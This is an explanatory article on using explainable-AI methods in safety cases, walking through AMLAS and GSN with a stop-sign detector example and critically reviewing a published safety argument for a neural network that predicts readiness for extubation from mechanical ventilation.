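# Explainable AI in safety lifecycles: tracing and judging AI decisions

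## Safety cases, traceability and the main kinds of explanation

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning research that develops explanation methods, which produce human-readable accounts of why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves overall. Engineers who work on hospital software, trains, cars and aircraft want these methods to help make and check safety arguments. Before a component that can hurt people goes into service, its developer has to argue that it is safe enough, and an assessor independent of the developer has to be able to check that argument. With conventional software, the assessor can read the design and compare it with a specification. The assessor can do neither with a trained neural network, and explanation methods have been proposed as a partial substitute.

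### The safety lifecycle

The safety lifecycle is the order in which safety engineers work, from finding hazards through design, testing and approval to operation, monitoring and incident investigation. *Controlling Risks* (2012), a set of lecture slides from the US Particle Accelerator School (USPAS), gives a typical version. Engineers analyse the risks, decide which protective system will handle each one, write a safety requirements specification, design and build, install and validate, operate and maintain, and manage modifications until decommissioning. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, follows much the same order. Its publisher, the IEC, puts hazard analysis first, then safety requirements, then the allocation of each requirement to a part of the system.

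The order matters because later stages check against the results of earlier ones. Validation compares the finished system with the requirements, and the requirements exist to control the hazards that the analysis found, so an omission near the start can pass every later check. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 control-system incidents. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, compared with 20% for changes after commissioning and 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small and the systems are old, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) carries the analysis over unchanged from a 1995 edition. But the figures suggest that specification was a weak point even for systems that engineers could specify.

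### What a learned model takes away

Much of a learned model's specification is never written down. One HD video frame holds more than six million numbers, and nobody can write the rule that maps them to "stop sign". Developers instead collect labelled pictures, and a training algorithm finds a function that fits them. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, describe the data as encoding the requirements. Anything missing from the pictures is therefore missing from the requirements too. The trained function is also hard to review, because it consists of a great many numerical weights and a reader cannot identify the ones that handle stop signs.

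Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, replaces the missing specification with a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

Here *I* is the set of all possible inputs, *A* the assumptions about the setting (such as a clean camera), *M* the system and *G* the guarantee its output must satisfy. Whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantee must hold. No one can prove this for every possible image, so Burton instead requires the probability that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions do, to reach a stated acceptance level. Each input is weighted by how often it occurs in service.

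Engineers have to estimate that share from a test sample, and the estimate depends on the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose a detector misses 2% of stop signs in clear air and 30% in fog, and the acceptance level is 95%. On a test set with 1% foggy images, it succeeds 97.7% of the time and passes. On a route where a fifth of the driving is in fog, it succeeds 92.4% of the time and fails. Burton points out that nobody knows the true mix of conditions in an environment as open as road traffic. Pass rates alone are therefore usually not enough to support the safety argument, and Burton asks for further evidence about the model's weaknesses, some of it from examining the model's internals. Explanation methods might supply that evidence.

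Large general-purpose models create further problems for safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede that traditional safety engineering already handles probabilistic risk and humans in the loop. They worry that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update the model without the system owner having any say. The owner can then no longer freeze the version that the assessor approved. Guidance for combining AI with functional safety is still unfinished. Part 3 of the technical specification TS 22440, which gives worked examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period in April 2026.

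### Claims, argument and evidence

The assessor checks the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues break it into claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results; and the argument, which is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claims. People most easily leave out the argument. For example, a 97% pass rate does not support a safety claim until someone explains why 97% is enough and why the tests resemble the conditions of use.

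Many industries draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented hazard from *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), in which a self-driving car fails to detect a stop sign and enters a junction at speed.

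| Element | Shape | What it holds | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The object detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning from sub-claims to a claim | Argue over development, then over deployment |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Verification results |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that limits the claim | Description of the roads and weather |
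| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The hazard analysis found the right requirements |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice | Why the chosen accuracy measure is adequate |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself. A well-formed diagram can still contain a bad argument, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that using the notation does not establish that what it documents is true. The diagram helps an assessor by showing every inference and every unsupported statement, so that each can be challenged.

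### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to the stop-sign case. AMLAS is a method the University of York published as guidance in 2021 for building a safety case around a machine-learned component. Each stage of the method produces named records and a piece of GSN argument that refers to them.

1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers take the requirements that came out of the hazard analysis and allocate some to the component, without yet mentioning machine learning. They work from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable (compared with a careful human driver, for instance), how many camera frames show each sign, and how far the car needs to stop. The result is requirement SR1: the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign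 is within 80 metres.
2. Requirements assurance. SR1 means nothing to a training algorithm, so engineers translate it. MLR1 demands a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Mean average precision is a score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. MLR2 demands the same score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
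3. Data management. The team sets requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and keeps a verification set away from the developers. In the example the pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove irrelevant signs. Heavy rain turns out to be scarce, and the team adds synthetic images.
4. Model learning. Developers train many candidate models, choose one and write down why in a development log. Here they start from a network already used in a self-driving truck, on the reasoning that the scenes look similar.
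5. Model verification. Testing that is independent of development uses deliberately hard images. An illustrative plot shows the score falling as fog thickens and dropping below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the test's scale.
6. Model deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so engineers repeat the tests on the real hardware. They also log their assumptions about operating conditions and set up monitoring for departures from them.

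The team can repeat earlier stages, so a failure in fog at stage 5 may lead them to collect more foggy pictures or change the requirement. AMLAS as written covers models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Engineers can seldom label a single action by such a system as safe, so they have to judge whole sequences of actions. In this version, stage 3 produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed data sets.

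### Following the links in both directions

Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from a hazard through requirements and evidence to a claim, and from a decision back to its causes. In the forward direction, the missed stop sign leads to SR1, which leads to MLR1 and MLR2. The fog tests check those two requirements, and the test results support the claim, recorded as a GSN goal, that the model satisfies them. The development log records why the team picked this model over the other candidates.

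Every link in the stop-sign chain is on file, but an assessor would probably question at least two of them. Mean average precision mixes several kinds of error, so two detectors can both score 0.90 while missing different numbers of signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask for a justification that meeting the threshold ensures the original requirements are met. SR1 also has a gap. If a tester averages over all signs, a detector could miss one of every twenty signs in all of its frames and still reach 95%. A limit on successive errors, which Burton lists among the guarantees a contract can include, would close this gap.

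Now suppose the car is in service and drives through a stop sign in fog. An investigator starts from the recorded frames and the detector's outputs and works backwards. If the fog was thicker than 0.5, the car was outside its verified range, and the investigator examines the monitoring that should have caught this. Otherwise, the investigator checks the verification results, then how many training images combined fog with a partly hidden sign, then the log entry about the truck's network. If all of that is in order, the threshold in MLR1 or the original hazard analysis may be at fault. Each of these faults would cast doubt on a different claim in the safety case.

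The records cannot show why this network missed this sign, because they contain only what people chose and measured, not what the weights computed on that frame. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) uses "traceability" in a narrower sense, to mean the ability to reconstruct how a model reaches a specific output and which features influenced it. The paper relies on explanation methods to provide that ability.

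### What each kind of explanation returns

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for its own structure to serve as the explanation. A model that people cannot read directly needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue that one should establish what type of object each explanation method returns before comparing quality, and they develop this argument using the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800. The entries in the last column below are invented.

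| Family | Object returned | What it might look like for the missed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The model itself: a short rule list, a small tree, a weighted sum | "Brake if three of the last five frames contain a sign" |
| Feature attribution | One number per input | Fog −0.30, apparent size of sign +0.12 |
| Saliency map | Highlighted regions of the image | A bright patch on the pole, nothing on the red octagon |
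| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that gives a different output | The same frame with thinner fog, in which the detector finds the sign |
| Example-based method | Cases from the data | The five most similar training images, all in clear weather |
| Concept-based method | A score for each human-named idea | "Octagon" has a weak effect, "roadside pole" a strong one |
| Structural causal model | A directed graph with equations | Fog → low contrast → missed sign → no braking |
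| Reasoning trace | Text written by the model | "Road ahead is clear, so maintain speed" |

The interpretable rule in the first row operates on the detector's output rather than on pixels. This is typical because short rules work well on a few meaningful quantities and badly on raw images. A readable rule can still be a bad one, but a reviewer can at least see what to object to.

Saliency maps apply feature attribution to images. They show which regions a model's output was sensitive to, but not which features in those regions it responded to. A highlighted patch over a stop sign could come from a network that recognises octagons or from one that responds to anything red. To identify those features, concept-based methods test whether a concept such as "octagon" corresponds to a pattern in the network's internal activity. They also test whether that pattern affects the output, but they can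 only score concepts that somebody thought to test.

Counterfactual explanations are easy to act on, but a single frame usually has many of them. Thinner fog, a larger sign or a brighter sky might each flip the output, and each counterfactual shows one such change. Example-based methods return real cases. The simplest retrieve the most similar training images, while influence functions estimate which training cases contributed most to an output.

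Unlike the other kinds of explanation, a structural causal model predicts what happens when someone intervenes. If foggy frames in the data are mostly early-morning frames, both fog and darkness will be associated with missed signs, and observation alone may not separate their effects. An intervention that adds artificial fog to midday frames does separate them, because it changes the fog but not the light. The model's causal arrows come from data and the analyst's assumptions, and they can be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues stress that returning the right type of object is necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument.

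Reasoning traces are the newest kind of explanation and the easiest to read. Some driving models now output, along with the planned path, a structured sentence that gives an action, a target and a reason. The model generates this sentence the same way it generates any other output, so the stated reason may not match what determined the action.

### The Shapley formula, with two inputs

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, rests on a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Treat each input as a player and the model's output as the payoff. With *N* the set of all *n* inputs, *S* a group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present, the share of input *i* is

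$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when input *i* joins the group. Weighting by the fraction averages that change over every order in which the inputs could join.

Suppose a model with two inputs, A and B, outputs 0.20 with neither, 0.50 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Adding A first raises the output by 0.30, from 0.20 to 0.50, and adding it after B raises the output by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80. A's share is the average of these changes, 0.40. For B the changes are 0.10 and 0.30, so its share is 0.20. The shares add up to 0.60, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither. The formula guarantees this equality for any model.

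The attributions do not show how the inputs interact. In the same example, A and B together raise the output by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this surplus evenly between them. A second model outputs 0.20 with neither input, 0.60 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Its inputs do not interact, yet A again gets 0.40 and B gets 0.20. The two models therefore have identical attributions when both inputs are present, but if each sounds an alarm above 0.55, only the second does so with A alone.

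Two practical matters affect how far to trust a SHAP value. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst has to fill the gap with an average or values sampled from the data, and this choice can change the shares. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with each added input, exceeding a million at twenty inputs, so for many models the software estimates the shares instead of computing them exactly.

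### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have one without the other, and which one it has matters a great deal for safety. For example, a stop-sign detector may learn to react to roadside poles because stop signs in the training pictures nearly always stand on one. A saliency map that highlights the red octagon would then look right but be false, and it may persuade an assessor to accept a defective model. A map that highlights the pole would expose the defect, even though it looks wrong. People who choose explanation methods by how sensible the output seems will tend to reject the faithful map.

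*Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that a complex decision may need a complex explanation, which people then struggle to understand. A short explanation usually leaves something out, and the reader cannot tell from it whether the missing part mattered.

The literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) notes that faithfulness is hard to measure because no true explanation is available for comparison. Researchers therefore use partial tests. If the explanation is a small model that imitates the large one, they can check whether the two give the same outputs. Frequent disagreement rules the explanation out, but agreement doesn't prove it faithful, since several imitators may match the model equally well while offering different reasons. For saliency maps, testers blank out the highlighted pixels, most important first, and measure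 how fast the model's confidence falls. However, some of the fall may occur because a partly blanked picture is unlike anything in the training data. Testers can also run a method twice on the same case, because some methods give a different answer each time. The review suggests judging explanations by whether they help people debug models, which at least gives a result that can be scored.

Explanations seem best kept in a supporting role. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) states that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has the properties its users want. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* recommends including explanations in the hazard log and the safety case, but as corroboration alongside tests of performance, bias and safety.

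Stakeholders, meaning anyone who has to judge or act on the system's decisions, differ in how much faithfulness matters to them and whether they can check it. A developer wants to know what the model wrongly relies on, and can tolerate many misleading explanations if a few lead to real bugs. An assessor asks whether an explanation supports the specific claim it is cited for. A regulator asks whether the safety case meets the rules, and whether it still does after an update. An investigator needs to separate the root cause of one event from its symptoms, and a ranking of inputs is poorly suited to that. An affected person may want to know what would have had to be different to change the decision, and a counterfactual comes closest to showing this.

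*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) separates explanations that give a certification authority confidence from explanations that help the end user operate the system. It also reports that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. Certification authorities can respond by asking for more tests. But a train driver or an intensive-care nurse has to decide immediately whether to act on an output. They cannot run a pixel-blanking test and can judge only whether the explanation looks reasonable.

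## A safety argument for a model that predicts when patients can leave a ventilator

A patient who cannot breathe unaided may need a ventilator, which pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Clinicians call inserting the tube intubation, removing it extubation, and the process of getting the patient off the machine weaning. If they extubate too early, they may have to put the tube back, sometimes urgently. If they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of pneumonia and other complications. Hospitals follow no single weaning protocol. In *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which up to 25% of patients needed the tube again.

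*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that estimates, hour by hour, whether a patient is ready for extubation. It also presents a partial safety case for the network, with three kinds of post-hoc explanation as evidence. The work is a demonstration, and the model was not in clinical use. The paper gives enough detail for a reader to check most of the steps from data to claim, and several of those steps are weak.

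### The requirement and the data

The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Unlike the stop-sign requirement, it sets no numerical limit, such as how many hours early or late a prediction may be, so an assessor has nothing to compare a test result with.

The data come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team began with 8,860 admissions involving invasive ventilation. Removing children and patients who died in hospital left 7,328, and removing admissions with missing or plainly wrong values left 2,685. The team then dropped 137 patients who had spent less than eight hours on the ventilator, probably after routine surgery, and 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Of the remaining 2,299 admissions, the team used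 1,839 for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for the final test.

The team turned each admission into a series of hourly records with 25 features, including age, weight, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels, depth of sedation, ventilator settings and the result of any spontaneous breathing trial, a supervised test in which the patient breathes with little or no help. They filled each missing value with the previous one or, if there was none, with a later one. Some test records may therefore contain information that the model would not have when used at the bedside.

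The exclusions matter more because the main danger is premature extubation, yet the team removed the failed extubations before splitting the data. The test set therefore contains none of the patients for whom the clinicians are most likely to have acted too soon. For each hour, the model is scored against what the Boston clinicians did with patients who turned out well. A high score shows that the model's timing matches theirs, not that their timing was best. *Limitations of Retrospective Machine Learning Models for Predicting Tracheostomy After Cardiac Surgery* raises a similar objection to models that predict which patients will need a surgical airway. That outcome depends partly on local practice and individual clinicians' judgement, so the models will probably do worse at another hospital.

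### Choosing the neural network

The team compared a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design best known for image recognition, with five other kinds of model. The main measure was AUC-ROC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. This area equals the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the 2022 results, the CNN scored 0.923 and logistic regression, which people can read as a weighted sum, scored 0.827.

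| Model | Accuracy (2021) | Recall (2021) | AUC-ROC (2021) | AUC-ROC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 86% | 86% | 0.94 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary neural network | 85% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 84% | 0.83 | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 70% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 81% | 74% | 0.74 | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 87% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.748 |

The 2021 columns contain an odd pattern. For each of the five alternatives, recall and AUC-ROC agree to within a point. For the CNN they differ by eight points. To compute the area properly, an analyst needs each model's graded scores. If the analyst supplies only final yes-or-no answers, the area reduces to

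$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_0)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the shares of positive and negative cases that the model gets right. Recall averaged over both classes is the same quantity. The likeliest explanation is that the team scored the alternatives on yes-or-no answers and the CNN on graded ones. On equal terms the CNN would then have about 0.86 against 0.83 for logistic regression, and most of its lead would disappear. The 2022 results change several figures, most of all for the support vector machine, but they leave logistic regression where it was, so the doubt probably carries over. The code is public, and an assessor could settle the question by rerunning the comparison.

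There are other reasons for caution. The random forest had slightly higher accuracy than the CNN in 2021. Jia and colleagues also tuned the CNN's architecture extensively and describe no similar effort for the alternatives. The CNN's convolution layers have a kernel size of 1, so each processes one position of its input at a time. People usually choose a CNN to detect patterns across neighbouring values, which these layers cannot do, so a large lead over an ordinary neural network is surprising.

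### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid this kind of choice. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that they should use inherently interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

Rudin finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and processing the data again. On this view, a comparison on a fixed dataset understates the value of a readable model because it leaves out the improvements people make after they understand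 what the model is doing.

Another part concerns the explanations. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the original model and could replace it. A simple model that imitates another may also give the wrong reasons for its outputs. Rudin's example involves COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so the simple model could have used race as a stand-in for inputs that COMPAS used.

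Rudin also argues that judges and doctors often know something that is not in the database, and have trouble combining it with a score when they can't see what went into it. Complicated models also make data-entry mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does.

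One argument against choosing a readable model is that it can harm more patients if it makes more mistakes. Taken at face value, the 2022 figures mean that logistic regression would put about 17 in every 100 pairs of cases in the wrong order, compared with about 8 for the CNN. A hospital that chose logistic regression for its readability would be accepting some of those extra errors in patient care. Readability is also a matter of degree. Jia and colleagues point out that even a simple type of model becomes hard to interpret when it has many dissimilar inputs, and Rudin estimates that people can handle about seven items at once, far fewer than the 25 clinical measurements in the weighted sum.

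Rudin accepts that some applications might need an opaque model, but had not found one. Rudin expects simple and complex models to perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and the ventilator data seem to fit that description because they are structured records with features that clinicians chose for their meaning. Better performance could justify an opaque model in principle, but the performance gap here may be mostly an artefact. A fairer test would tune logistic regression, or a small rule list, as much as the CNN and score every model the same way.

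The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to simplified models that imitate the original. It applies less well to counterfactuals, which report the model's actual output for a changed input rather than an approximation of it. Anyone can confirm a counterfactual by running the model again, though it can still be incomplete, and people can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Influence functions and the failed extubations

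The first explanation method in the safety case concerns the training data. Clinicians may have acted too early in failed extubations, and a model trained on these cases might learn to predict readiness too early. To study the effect, the team trained one CNN without these patients and another with them, and found only a slight difference in overall accuracy. The team then randomly picked a test case on which the two networks disagreed. According to the record, the patient had stayed on the ventilator. The network trained without failed extubations predicted this correctly, while the other predicted that the patient was ready for extubation.

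To find out which training cases had pushed the second network towards its mistake, the team used influence functions, in the form developed by Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The direct method would be to delete one training case, retrain the network, see how the prediction changes, and repeat this for every case. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a training case $z$ and a test case $z_{\text{test}}$, it is

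$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $L$ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one case. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction of weight change that would increase the loss on that case. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and describes how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. A positive $I$ means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the test prediction worse. Removing one of $n$ training cases should change the test loss by about $-I/n$.

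As a toy example of the estimate, suppose a model predicts the same number for everyone and its loss is half the squared error. Its ten training values, one of which is 13, average 4, so it predicts 4. For a test value of 0, the loss is 8. The gradients are 4 for the test value and −9 for the training value of 13, and $H$ is 1, so the influence is 36. Dividing this by the ten training values gives a predicted fall in test loss of 3.6 if the 13 is removed. Retraining without the 13 gives an average of 3 and a test loss of 4.5, so the actual fall is 3.5.

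For the ventilator patient, the team ranked all the training cases and examined the 15 most helpful and the 15 most harmful. Three of the 15 harmful cases came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential failure cases, more were harmful than helpful. The team concluded that including such patients could make the model predict readiness too soon, so it left them out and continued with the first network.

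This evidence is weak. Failed extubations made up about a tenth of the admissions, so one or two would be expected among any 15 cases if every admission contributed equally. The test case was also chosen from those where the networks disagreed and the one trained without failed extubations was right. A fair check would include cases where the other network was right. The decision to exclude these patients also hardly depended on the explanation, because Jia and colleagues had already excluded them in 2021 on the clinical ground that their weaning schedules could mislead the model.

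Influence functions are less dependable for neural networks than for simpler models. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that they were fairly accurate for small CNNs but often wrong for very deep ones, and that accuracy depended strongly on the choice of test case. The ventilator network is small, which makes accurate estimates more likely, but the result still rests on one test case. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the estimates matched retraining poorly even for ordinary multilayer networks. They better matched the effect of adjusting a trained network while penalising changes from its current weights and predictions. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues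 considered the reason for the fragility still unclear.

The team had already trained both networks, so it could have compared them directly on every patient in the test set and on the patients whose extubations failed. It may well be right to leave the failed extubations out of training, but because they were also left out of testing, nobody knows how often the model would have predicted that those patients were ready.

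### The feature ranking and the weaning checklist

The next piece of evidence is meant to show that the network bases its predictions on medically sensible factors. The team used an attribution method called DeepLIFT, which runs the network on a patient's record and on a reference input, compares each neuron's activity in the two runs, and gives each input feature a score for its share of the difference in output. An output above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue, so a positive score means the feature pushed the prediction towards continued ventilation.

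The five features with the highest average importance across the whole dataset were the patient's score on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode, the peak pressure during a breath, and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published weaning checklist. The checklist's first entry is that patients be "cooperative and pain free", which corresponds to the sedation score, and its third covers both oxygen fraction and PEEP. The team defended ventilator mode and peak pressure on general clinical grounds and also consulted clinicians.

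This agreement is less informative than it looks. The team had chosen all 25 features from the weaning literature and clinical judgement, so nearly any of them would have looked reasonable at the top of the list. Only five (admission type, ethnicity, gender, age and weight) would have looked obviously out of place. A random ranking would put none of these in the top five about 29% of the time.

A bigger problem is that clinicians control or influence the features that did rank highest. They set the ventilator mode, oxygen fraction and PEEP, control sedation through drugs, and affect the peak pressure through their settings. When they think a patient is nearly ready, they lighten sedation, reduce the support and switch to a mode that lets the patient breathe. A network could predict extubation quite well by recognising these preparations. Its ranking would match the checklist because the clinicians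 were following something like it, but its advice would come after they had largely made up their minds. *Predicting Successful Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation* (Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a reduction in PEEP as the outcome to predict, which shows how closely that setting follows the weaning process. The Boston records also include hours on non-invasive support, which works without the tube, and for those hours the ventilator mode may nearly reveal the answer.

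Clinicians' approval therefore shows that the ranking is plausible, but they can't tell from the ranking whether the network detects that a patient has recovered or that a colleague has started weaning. To separate the two, the team could retrain the network without the clinician-controlled features, or test it only on the hours before anyone changed the ventilator settings.

The reference input creates further problems. It sets every feature, including heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, to its lowest recorded value. No real patient looks like that, yet the network outputs 0.13 for it, a confident prediction of readiness for extubation. All the scores measure differences from this reference. A feature at its minimum also automatically scores zero. For the one patient whose scores Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the spontaneous breathing rate scored zero because its value was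 zero, and they caution that it might matter in other cases.

The near-zero scores for ethnicity and gender also do not prove that the model does not rely on sensitive attributes, although the 2021 paper interprets them that way. Scores can be positive or negative, so a feature that moves the prediction towards extubation for some patients and away from it for others could average out near zero. Other features may also carry some of the same information. Comparing error rates between groups of patients would test for bias more directly.

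### Changing the prediction for one patient

The team used counterfactuals to assess robustness. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), a doctoral thesis that covers the same case, borrows the idea of a "single point of failure" from safety engineering. If changing one input can reverse a prediction, an error in that input could mislead the clinician. A prediction is more robust when several inputs have to change together to reverse it.

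The team used DiCE, a program that searches for varied counterfactuals that stay close to the original record and don't change fixed features such as age. They applied it to the record of a 78-year-old woman, for whom the model's output was 0.93, a firm prediction that ventilation should continue. DiCE produced three altered versions of her record for which the model's output was below 0.5.

| | First | Second | Third |
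|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 10 → 5 | 10 → 5 | 10 → 5 |
| Breathing trial | No result → passed | No result → passed | No result → passed |
| Ventilator mode | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Other changes | Respiratory rate 24 → 26; arterial oxygen 124 → 108 | Heart rate, oxygen fraction, mean airway pressure, spontaneous breathing rate, sedation score, arterial oxygen | Oxygen saturation 98 → 96; tidal volume 541 → 560 |
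| Features changed | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| New output | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

From this, Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features must change to reverse the prediction, and that the model is robust for this patient. But the table shows only that DiCE found two ways of reversing the prediction with five changes. DiCE does not try every smaller combination, so five may not be the minimum. The 2021 paper gives some evidence that fewer would be enough. The team took the second altered record and put arterial oxygen back from 118 to 124, and the output moved only from 0.168 to 0.169. If arterial oxygen matters as little in the first record, four changes are enough there. PEEP, the breathing trial and the ventilator mode change in all three records, and changing only those three might be enough. Running the model on a few more inputs would test this.

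Counting features also assumes that they can go wrong separately. A clinician who starts a breathing trial may change the mode and lower PEEP as part of the same procedure, so one decision can change three of the features. A breathing trial is itself a test of readiness, often the last one before extubation, so it is unsurprising that adding a passed trial to the record makes the model more likely to predict that the patient is ready.

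A prediction that is hard to reverse isn't always desirable, because a model that ignored its inputs would never change its answer and would be useless. A collapse in a patient's oxygen level should be enough on its own to reverse a prediction that the patient is ready to leave the ventilator. A useful robustness test would distinguish changes that should alter the answer, such as a real deterioration, from those that should not, such as a small measurement error. It would also need many patients, and the team notes that a robustness score would require investigating more of the dataset.

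A clinician could mistake the same table for advice. Halving PEEP and changing the mode would lower the model's output, but the patient might still be unable to breathe safely without the tube. Some of the smaller changes, such as the faster breathing and lower arterial oxygen in the first record, would usually count as slight deteriorations. Jia and colleagues suggest that such tables could draw attention to relevant information while clinicians make their own plan.

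### The safety argument, node by node

The team assembled this evidence in a GSN diagram. The top goal, G0, is the claim that the model meets the timely-extubation requirement. Two context boxes identify the model (C1) and the requirement (C2). Strategy S1 divides the argument by phase of development, with a third context box (C3) describing the development process. The other goals are as follows.

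| Goal | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | Undeveloped |
| G2 | Algorithm selection considered performance against explainability | G8 |
| G8 | The CNN outperforms intrinsically explainable methods | AUC-ROC results (Sn1) |
| G3 | Model learning reflects the safety requirement | G15; needs more evidence |
| G15 | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influence functions (Sn2) |
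| G4 | Verification and validation show the requirement is met | G5, G6 and G7 |
| G5 | Analytical and technical validation | Undeveloped |
| G6 | Performance | AUC-ROC results (Sn1) |
| G7 | Clinical validation | G9 and G10 |
| G9 | Robustness | G11 and G12; needs more evidence |
| G11 | The counterfactual method was a reasonable choice | Written reasons (Sn3) |
| G12 | Counterfactuals show robustness for a specific patient | Counterfactual table (Sn4) |
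| G10 | Valid clinical association | G13 and G14 |
| G13 | The feature-importance method was a reasonable choice | Written reasons (Sn5) |
| G14 | Clinical evidence supports the feature importance | DeepLIFT ranking (Sn6) |

Explanations directly support G15, G12 and G14. If an assessor rejected all three, clinical validation would have no evidence beyond the reasons for choosing the methods, and the argument would rest almost entirely on the AUC-ROC results. Those results appear under both G8 and G6, so a mistake in the comparison would weaken the claims about both model selection and performance. G6 is weak in any case, because outperforming other models doesn't show that a model is good enough.

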